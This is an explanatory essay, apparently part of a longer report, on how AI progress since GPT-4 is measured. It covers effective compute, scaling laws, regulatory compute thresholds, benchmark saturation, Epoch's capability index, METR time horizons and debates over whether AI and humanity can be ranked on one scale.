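This is about 40 times GPT-4's compute. The duration and the 40% are assumptions, and a run twice as long at twice the speed would use 160 times GPT-4's compute. The range is only 1.6 to 2.2 orders of magnitude. OpenAI's next step may be larger, since PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* mentions plans for 400,000 GPUs.

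### What better algorithms add

Training compute alone can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks with a sixth of the training compute. Its developers trained 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A sixfold reduction in 21 months is about 2.8-fold a year, and the true efficiency gain must be larger because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

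Effective compute includes such savings, but estimates of their size differ enormously:

- **About 3-fold a year.** Genewein and colleagues cite this figure for image recognition, from studies of how much computation it takes to match a well-known program from 2012. Work on language models up to 2023 found a similar rate. These language studies measure how well models predict text, so they leave out post-training.
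- **About 6-fold a year.** This comes from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who combined scores from many benchmarks. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training and better data.
- **16- to 60-fold a year.** Aaron Scher, in *Catch-up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of benchmark performance he followed the least compute with which anyone had reached it. The median rate across levels was 16-fold, and an average using his own weights was 60-fold. He called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

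Scher's 16- to 60-fold rate is better evidence of how soon others can match a frontier model than of how much the frontier itself has gained. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, while a company at the frontier has no better model to copy. The small model's compute total also leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Training aimed at popular benchmarks would also make the small models look more efficient than they are.

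It is also doubtful that a single multiplier can describe algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important inventions of the past decade in small training runs and could explain only a small part of the compute savings that others had estimated. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, above all the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Replacing an older design with a transformer might save little compute in a small experiment and a great deal in a large one. An estimate of a "thousandfold" improvement therefore applies only to a particular scale and a particular older method.

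To see what the disagreement does to a comparison with GPT-4, take a model released in September 2026, three and a half years later, and trained with as much raw compute as Grok 4. If $g$ is the yearly algorithmic gain, the difference in orders of magnitude is

$$\log_{10} 25 + 3.5 \log_{10} g$$

| Yearly gain $g$ | Orders of magnitude from algorithms | With raw compute added | Effective compute relative to GPT-4 |
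|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1,200 times |
| 6 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 13,000 times |
| 16 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 410,000 times |
| 60 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 42 million times |

Estimates of the effective compute gap between the same two models thus range from 3 to more than 7 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's pace of one order of magnitude a year would have produced 3.5 by then. Progress is slightly behind that pace on the lowest estimate, but on the two highest the industry has already passed his best guess for the end of 2027. His forecast is hard to score because nobody can measure effective compute directly.

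Some authors also count post-training as a separate factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses annual growth factors of 4.5 for raw compute, 3 for algorithms and 3 for post-training, the last from an informal estimate by Anthropic. Their product is about 40 a year, or 5.6 orders of magnitude in three and a half years. Combining the post-training factor of 3 with the 6-fold estimate double-counts some gains, because the 6-fold estimate already includes some post-training.

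### What a thousandfold increase buys

Researchers describe the return on compute with *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to many training runs. These usually predict a model's error in guessing the next token of a text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability $p$, its error on that token is $-\ln p$, and the average over all tokens is the *loss*, also called log-perplexity. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the form

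$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink as the model and the training text grow. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found problems in the original fit and published corrected constants in 2024: $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

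Suppose a company has GPT-4's compute, $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and uses 20 tokens for every parameter, which is close to the best ratio. Since $C = 6ND = 120N^2$, the model has about 410 billion parameters and needs 8.2 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of

$$1.817 + 0.044 + 0.039 = 1.901$$

after rounding. Repeating the calculation with more compute gives:

| Compute relative to GPT-4 | Parameters (trillion) | Tokens (trillion) | Loss | Reduction from the row above |
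|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 8.2 | 1.901 | |
| 10 | 1.3 | 26 | 1.873 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 82 | 1.854 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 258 | 1.842 | 0.012 |

Increasing compute a thousandfold lowers the loss by 3%. The reducible part of the loss, the excess over $E$, falls by a factor of 3.4, and each further tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. These values extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used models of up to 16 billion parameters. Training at the scale in the last row would also require more text than developers can easily find. Aschenbrenner estimated that one large collection of web pages contains about 30 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, and repeating the same text soon stops helping.

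The philosopher Toby Ord draws a pessimistic conclusion from such curves in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In an earlier law from OpenAI, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Halving it therefore takes $2^{20}$, about a million times as much compute. Ord argues that the returns to scale are very poor and that progress looked fast because companies increased their spending so quickly. More generally, if a measure of skill $S$ follows

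$$S = a + b \log_{10} C$$

then every extra $b$ points cost ten times as much as the previous $b$. Equal steps in skill require exponentially growing compute. On this account, a model with a thousand times GPT-4's effective compute is three steps better, and "a thousand times" describes the bill.

But a small change in loss can bring a large change in what a model can do. The average covers every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. If the whole reduction of 0.059 in the table fell on one token in fifty, the model would typically give each of those tokens 19 times the probability it gave before. Those could be the tokens that decide whether a proof is valid. Long tasks magnify improvements as well. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps finishes a task of 500 steps 0.7% of the time. If the rate falls to 0.3%, it finishes 22% of the time. (This assumes that mistakes are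 independent and that the model can't correct them.)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should track the loss of their *base models*, which have not yet gone through post-training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. After OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, its systems began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

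Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and 0.76 means 47%. Few people would have guessed from this increase of seven percentage points that the models would start to solve open problems. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The law may predict loss well but be of little help in predicting what a model can do.

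The same data also weaken the case for a link between loss and ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He thinks OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If OpenAI's algorithms were also improving, it may have used those improvements to make its models smaller and cheaper at the same loss. Mowshowitz doubts that the mathematical breakthroughs show the effect of lower loss alone, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time.

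The loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that training on text still improves models. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, which can alter the loss per token without changing the model's ability. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but it can't be converted into a multiple of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, without saying how much each contributed.

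Genewein and colleagues leave open how quickly AI abilities will grow as effective compute increases. Exponential growth in effective compute would bring only linear gains in ability if diminishing returns are strong, but exponential gains if new abilities grow in proportion to effective compute. They note that scaling laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges, and that simple ones sometimes fail.

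### The price of a fixed capability

Another measure of progress since GPT-4 is what its level of performance costs today. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. One found that the price had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023, and the other found an average fall of 13-fold a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. At these rates, the price would fall by a factor of 280 to 8,000 over three and a half years, or 2.4 to 3.9 orders of magnitude.

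Prices continued to fall in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol as approaching Astra's quality at a much lower price, \$2 per million tokens read and \$10 per million written. The comparison is OpenAI's own, and a model that matches another on benchmarks may still do worse at real work.

The fall in price reflects better hardware and algorithms, but also cheaper ways to run a model and competition between sellers. Price per token can also mislead, because a model that thinks at length before answering uses more tokens on the same job.

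When a model becomes cheaper to run, developers can use more computation for each answer, which can improve the answers. In a 2021 study of the board game Hex, which Aschenbrenner cites, Andy Jones found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If the same ratio held for language models, a thousandfold fall in running costs could replace about 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. But Hex, like Go, has exact rules and a clear winner, so the ratio may be worse for open-ended questions.

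### Compute thresholds in law

Governments use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, so they don't have to judge how intelligent a model is. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. California's 2025 law SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the same threshold for its reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

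A developer can calculate a model's training FLOP before training starts, but many dangerous abilities become visible only afterwards. The threshold is a filter for choosing which models to examine. GPT-4 would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Extrapolating current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

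Better algorithms let increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, after two years a developer needs only $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for what once took $10^{25}$. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4, yet its training compute was a third of the EU threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. The EU partly allows for this, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

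According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross limits based on loss and other measurements until they can monitor their models better. Loss falls when base models improve, whether through more chips or better algorithms, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. But it is harder to compare between companies. Microsoft could report 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's scale only because it divided text into tokens the same way and OpenAI let it use the private test set. A limit on loss would also not capture gains from post-training, which made up nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 if Mowshowitz is right.

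## Test scores, capability indices and task length

Tests measure what a model can do, so they provide more direct evidence than training compute does for a claim that AI is smarter than people. But nearly all of them compare AI with individuals rather than with a civilisation, and none has a unit that would give "ten times as intelligent" a meaning.

### Benchmarks and their ceilings

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, as marked by a program or a person. Random guessing would average 25% on questions with four options. Chance also affects scores, especially on small sets. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 43 problems, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/43}$, or about 8 percentage points.

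A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems written for Epoch AI by professors and postdoctoral researchers. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name had scored 98%. By then Epoch AI had corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. A model slightly better than Astra and one vastly better could both score 100%.

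Errors in a test's answer key can keep even a perfect solver from scoring 100%, because some correct solutions count as wrong. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the earlier gap between the models' scores and 100% therefore came from errors in the test.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to near the maximum even faster. The benchmark puts the player in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 99.9% with one set of software and 62.7% with another, so whether the benchmark is saturated depends on which software the tester allows.

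*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument with a limited range. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test distinguishes well between models near that level of ability, but hardly at all between models well above or below it. Varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy. The remedy is more questions, but some take a mathematician weeks to write.

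Neither benchmark compares AI with a society. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, but each person plays alone. The human reference for FrontierMath Tier 4 is the one or few specialists who wrote each problem. A single mathematician would probably solve only the problems close to their own field, so Astra can beat any individual on the whole set. But these specialists had to know the answers to their own problems, so mathematicians as a group already have a perfect score, which a model can at best match. Any test with an answer key that people worked out has this limit, however hard its questions are. To show that AI exceeds what humanity can do together, a test needs problems that nobody has solved.

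### One scale from many tests

Because benchmarks saturate after a year or two, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra have few informative tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into a single scale through the models that took more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

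$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI). $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model with $C_m = D_b$ should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A program estimates all three together from a table of scores, much as exam organisers can compare pupils who sat different papers if enough pupils sat both.

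ARC-AGI, the first of the ARC benchmarks, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The formula predicts a score of 25% for a model with an ECI of 140 and 72% for one with an ECI of 150, a difference of 47 percentage points. The same ten-point gain in ECI from 166 to 176 raises the predicted score by only 1.1 percentage points, from 98.7% to 99.8%.

Epoch AI's capability index puts GPT-4 at 125.8. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 166 in September 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). Scores change slightly whenever new data arrive, and later figures for GPT-6 Astra are a little higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since topped the index.

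It is tempting to divide 166 by 125.8 and call Astra 32% more capable than GPT-4. The formula shows why this is a mistake. It uses only the difference $C_m - D_b$, so adding any constant $k$ to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions as they were:

$$(C_m + k) - (D_b + k) = C_m - D_b$$

| Constant added | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | Difference | Ratio | Predicted ARC-AGI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
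| 0 | 125.8 | 166 | 40.2 | 1.32 | 1.6% and 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,125.8 | 1,166 | 40.2 | 1.04 | 1.6% and 98.7% |
| −120 | 5.8 | 46 | 40.2 | 7.9 | 1.6% and 98.7% |

All three versions fit the evidence equally well, but Astra is 4% "more capable" in one and eight times as capable in another. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes changes no prediction. Epoch AI fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes absolute values as meaningless by themselves and treats the ECI as a linear, or interval, scale, so a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

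As with chess ratings, one can still get a multiple by using odds. A lead of 40.2 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{40.2\alpha}$, which is about 4,600 on ARC-AGI and 25 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same difficulty but with a slope $\alpha$ of only 0.08. These numbers differ even though they compare the same two models, so neither can be a general measure of how many times more capable Astra is.

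Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that even the intervals are real. Under the S-shaped function $\sigma$, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% takes two. Other functions of similar shape can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. He compares this to IQ, where test makers stretch the ranking of test-takers to fit a bell curve. The gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 because the test makers defined it that way.

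Lewis concedes that the choice of function makes little difference to the overall picture. The ECI's ranking of models is also unlikely to change much, since a model that does better on most tests usually ranks higher under any reasonable function. But a ranking doesn't measure whether one year's improvement was twice as large as the previous year's.

### How long a task can be

METR's *time horizon* uses a unit that everyone understands. METR pays skilled people to carry out tasks, most of them in software and machine learning, and records how long they take. They know the field but not the particular project. The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections, ranging from small software actions that take seconds to research engineering that takes a working day. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, in which a model attempts each task around eight times. METR's *Task-Completion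 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log_2 h - \log_2 t]\big)$$

At $t = h$ the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures how long the task takes a person. The model may finish in a few minutes.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope $\beta$ of 0.7, an invented but plausible value. It then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours and 20% of the time on tasks that take 64 hours. It reaches 99% success only when tasks are about ten minutes long. So a horizon of two working days doesn't mean people can safely leave the model alone with two days of work.

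GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". That is a 274-fold increase, or about eight doublings in three years, one every four and a half months. Like the percentage benchmarks, METR's task suite had reached its ceiling. It contains too few tasks long enough for the best models to fail, so METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

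The estimates were sensitive to METR's choices well before that. When METR changed the tasks and software for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. These changes are small beside a 274-fold increase, but they affect the growth rate, since lowering the old values and raising the new ones makes the trend steeper.

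In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relying on MIT Technology Review, reports that the exponential trend continues on tasks whose results a computer can check, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

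The time horizon is a ratio scale, so "274 times as long" is meaningful, but only as a statement about task length. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis shows that if horizon length measured capability, the 426-minute gain from this single version change would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

He suggests that the exponential growth comes from how people do tasks. The time a person needs seems to multiply with each step up in difficulty, so steady progress in difficulty produces exponential growth in task length. METR's data fit this idea well. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more tasks solved out of every hundred, so a straight line in the raw score and an exponential curve in hours describe the same results. The ECI also rises by a roughly constant amount per doubling, which was about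 5 points when Epoch AI launched it. On this view, nobody can tell from the two graphs whether AI is improving linearly or exponentially, because the answer depends on the choice of vertical axis.

One reply is that people pay for time, so a model that can take over jobs twice as long may be about twice as useful, even if it isn't twice as intelligent. Lewis himself considers this reading reasonable. It fits Musk's claim much better if the claim compares total output than if it is about hard problems.

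The human baseline is also uncertain. METR's engineers did some tasks from their everyday work about ten times as fast as the testers METR had hired to establish human completion times, so a "ten-hour task" can take one hour for someone who knows the code. The hired testers also failed or gave up fairly often, and Lewis puts their 50% horizon at about an hour and a half. Dividing Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon by that figure would imply that it is ten times as capable as a skilled engineer, which nobody at METR claims.

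Both scales show faster progress from 2024 on, but Lewis suggests that a change in the benchmarks could explain this. Around then, developers began training models to reason step by step, and testers began writing many more benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The new benchmarks separate models more sharply, by a factor of about 1.5 on average, so the same real improvement would show up as a larger gain. METR's suite has a similar change between its short and long tasks. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, but it is enough to show that the two scales share a weakness, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that progress sped up.

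### From 16 hours to a research field

Since the time horizon is in hours, one can ask how far it is from the work of a large organisation. Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires an AI to outperform tens of thousands of experts who work for 10 years. Taking 10,000 people and 2,000 working hours a year gives

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 2{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{hours}$$

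That is 12.5 million times as long as 16 hours, or $\log_2(1.25 \times 10^7) = 23.6$ doublings. Ngo's stricter standard, 8 billion people for a year, is $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ hours, or 39.9 doublings. The table uses three doubling times: METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 (89 days), the roughly four months from several later readings, and the slower trend since 2019 (207 days).

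| Doubling time | Years to 10,000 people for 10 years | Years to 8 billion people for 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| 4 months | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| 207 days | 13.4 | 22.6 |

If we count from spring 2026, the first column gives dates from about the start of 2032 to summer 2039. Musk's prediction of "2030 or 2031" for AI smarter than all of humanity would be too early even at the fastest pace in the table.

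The calculation treats the work of 10,000 people as one very long task for one person, so these dates are not forecasts. With a parallelisation penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, 10,000 researchers achieve only as much as 100 would without the penalty. The bar then falls to 2 million hours, and reaching it takes 17 doublings instead of 23.6. But a field also contains hundreds of specialisms, which would take one person lifetimes to learn, and this raises the bar by an unknown amount. Nobody has measured how a model's success on long individual tasks relates to its success on the work of a large group.

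No suite can test such a horizon either. To measure how long people take, METR would have to hire 10,000 people for a decade, several times over, and by then the tasks would be out of date. Past projects could be used instead, but the models' training data includes accounts of how they turned out.

The extrapolation also goes much further than the data. METR's record begins with GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds in 2019, and covers some 15 doublings up to Mythos Preview. The trend would have to hold for another 24. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because part of the speed came from *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. Developers can increase spending on it very quickly only while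 it is a small part of their budgets. Growth could instead speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

DeepMind's definition requires reliable success, so succeeding half the time would not satisfy it. With the slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, 99% success on tasks of a given length requires a 50% horizon about 95 times that length. That is 6.6 more doublings, which would take between a year and a half and almost four years at the rates in the table.

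The size of humanity also adds strangely little time. Ngo's standard involves 80,000 times as many hours as DeepMind's, but at the fastest pace a model would meet it only four years later, because exponential growth closes even large gaps quickly. If the horizon tracked the ability to replace organised groups, a model would go from matching one research field to matching the whole species in roughly the time between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. That might be what I. J. Good's intelligence explosion looks like, or it might be a sign that the hours no longer measure anything by that point.

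### Scales that include people

The ECI doesn't include human scores, so Astra's score of 166 doesn't show whether it is above or below any human. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add humans in *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). It used published human scores to enter nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as if each group were a model.

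A single scale failed at once. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the reverse. The ECI formula can't reproduce this. Since every slope is positive, a person with a higher $C$ than a model must have the higher expected score on every benchmark. The Lab therefore gave each test-taker four abilities and let every benchmark draw on them in different proportions. Its results describe the end of August 2026:

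| Ability | Best models compared with people | If recent trends continue |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Probably above average people, below experts | Level with a domain expert in spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above all nine groups | Already past |
| Long tasks with tools ("agentic") | About level with a skilled generalist | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
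| Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody ran the tests on recent models | No forecast |

So whether AI is ahead depends on the ability being measured. In science, the best model scored 95% on GPQA's hardest subset, while experts in the relevant field scored 81%. But on this axis every model since 2023, including those that could do no research at all, is above every human group. The Lab concludes that such tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

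The dates are weakly supported. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the statistical model gave stable results only after the Lab added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of ten runs produced a different answer, in which the best models remain below the average person on abstract puzzles. The top of the human range is a committee that answers exam questions together, which is closer to collective human ability than anything in METR's data but still far from a research field.

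*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to measure AI on a human scale. A language model rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. It followed written descriptions of each level, from 0 to 5 and above. A tested model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-4o and one large open model, the demand ratings predicted success or failure on individual questions with about 88% accuracy. An average benchmark score can't predict individual results in this way because it doesn't show which demands each question makes.

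The levels are meant to reflect how rare an ability is in the world's population. If a share $s$ of all people can do a task, its level on such a scale is

$$\ell = -\log_B s$$

where $B$ is the factor by which the share shrinks from one level to the next. With $B = 10$, one person in a thousand can do a task at level 3, and one in a million a task at level 6. This gives the numbers a meaning outside the set of models that happen to exist, which the ECI lacks. In practice, few tests have results from anything like a sample of all humanity, so the levels rest on judgement and extrapolation.

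This definition treats "all of humanity" as a population of individuals. The highest finite level is $\log_{10}(8 \times 10^9)$, or 9.9, where exactly one living person can do the task. If nobody can do it alone, $s$ is zero and the level is infinite. Civilisation designs modern computer chips from raw materials up every year, a task no person can do alone. An AI at level 9.9 on every scale would be smarter than each person, as Musk predicted for 2026 or 2027, but could still fall short of humanity "collectively".

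*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with one person rather than with all 8 billion. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test is based on a long-established theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities according to how test results correlate. The test covers ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

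The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 did well in mathematics and knowledge but scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because it retained nothing from a conversation unless software saved notes for it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. But they add the scores, so a system with nine perfect abilities and no memory would get 90%, while a geometric mean like Chojecki's would give it zero.

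Critics can also question whether abilities that vary together in people are the right categories for assessing software. The scale also stops at 100%, which represents one well-educated adult. A chess program that beats the world champion gets no more credit than a good amateur would. The measure can indicate how close AI is to a person, but it cannot compare AI with two people, let alone a society.

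### Whether there is one scale

Calling AI "smarter" than people assumes that both can be ranked on a single scale. There is good evidence that AI models can be ranked this way against each other. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one factor accounted for about 80% of the variation between language models on standard benchmarks, far more than the 30–50% that general intelligence typically accounts for in people. A model that is better at law questions is usually better at programming too.

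Part of that 80% comes from the range of models in the sample, which ran from small models to ones trained with thousands of times the compute. More compute improves nearly every ability. Similarly, in a group of people aged 4 to 18, vocabulary, arithmetic and even height would rise together, and the dominant factor would mostly reflect age. Among the best models of a given month, the ranking is less stable across subjects. Lee reports that in September 2026 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These differences are small beside the 40-point gain since GPT-4, so a single scale still summarises several years of model progress fairly well, but it is a poor guide to which current model to buy.

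The factor doesn't carry over to people. Lewis points out that a common scale works within a group whose members are built alike, such as human brains or language models. Tests made for one group would rank the other badly. He imagines a bat that judges people to have excellent sight and terrible echolocation. On this view, the *jaggedness* of AI, its mixture of abilities far above and far below ours, comes from treating the human profile as the smooth one.

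The latest models still have uneven, or "jagged", abilities. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with practice, and concluded that AI struggles to learn from experience. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would not count a system with such uneven abilities as AGI. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes his definition of AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" show, "and I mean all".

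A related weakness concerns *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what its name suggests. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee. The index may have ranked the models correctly, but a record score did not mean that the model could do the job. Developers may also train for popular benchmarks, which raises scores more than ability. Imperfect tests can still show that models are improving, which is the usual defence of them, but they don't show how large the remaining gap to a person is.

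Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 to found his own company, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists. In his view people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves, because they can't conceive of the problems they are unable to solve. In December 2025 he supported this by counting. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is on or off, the number of possible rules for answering yes or no to what the eye sees is

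$$2^{\,2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

A brain with $10^{14}$ synapses, each storing 32 bits, has at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ possible states, so it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of those rules.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can learn every possible rule, and nearly all the rules LeCun counted are random patterns that nothing in the world follows. People use one kind of brain for hunting, chess and aircraft design, so it is general in the ordinary sense. Hassabis's argument seems stronger for comparisons between AI and humanity, because these concern tasks that people do or want done. Neither humans nor AI can learn random patterns, so this limit gives neither an advantage.

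LeCun's more practical objection is that the tests leave out physical tasks. At Davos he argued that language models have succeeded "because language is easy". They can pass the bar exam, Kahn reports, but there are still no domestic robots. On this view, a scale built from written questions overstates how close AI is to people. A later result weakens the objection somewhat. According to Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for controlling robots. However, one simulated benchmark doesn't show that AI can control a real robot well enough to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

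In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) reject the common scale, writing that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns continuously by acting in the world. A language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, and it has no goals except those people give it. They conclude that asking which of the two is more intelligent makes no sense.

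These differences are real, and EBR-bench supports the point about learning. But things that work differently can still be compared by what they achieve, as a horse and a lorry can be compared by the loads they move. Riemer and Peter make such comparisons themselves when they write that AI will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract. If people and machines can be ranked on each task, there are many separate rankings, and problems arise only when someone tries to combine them.

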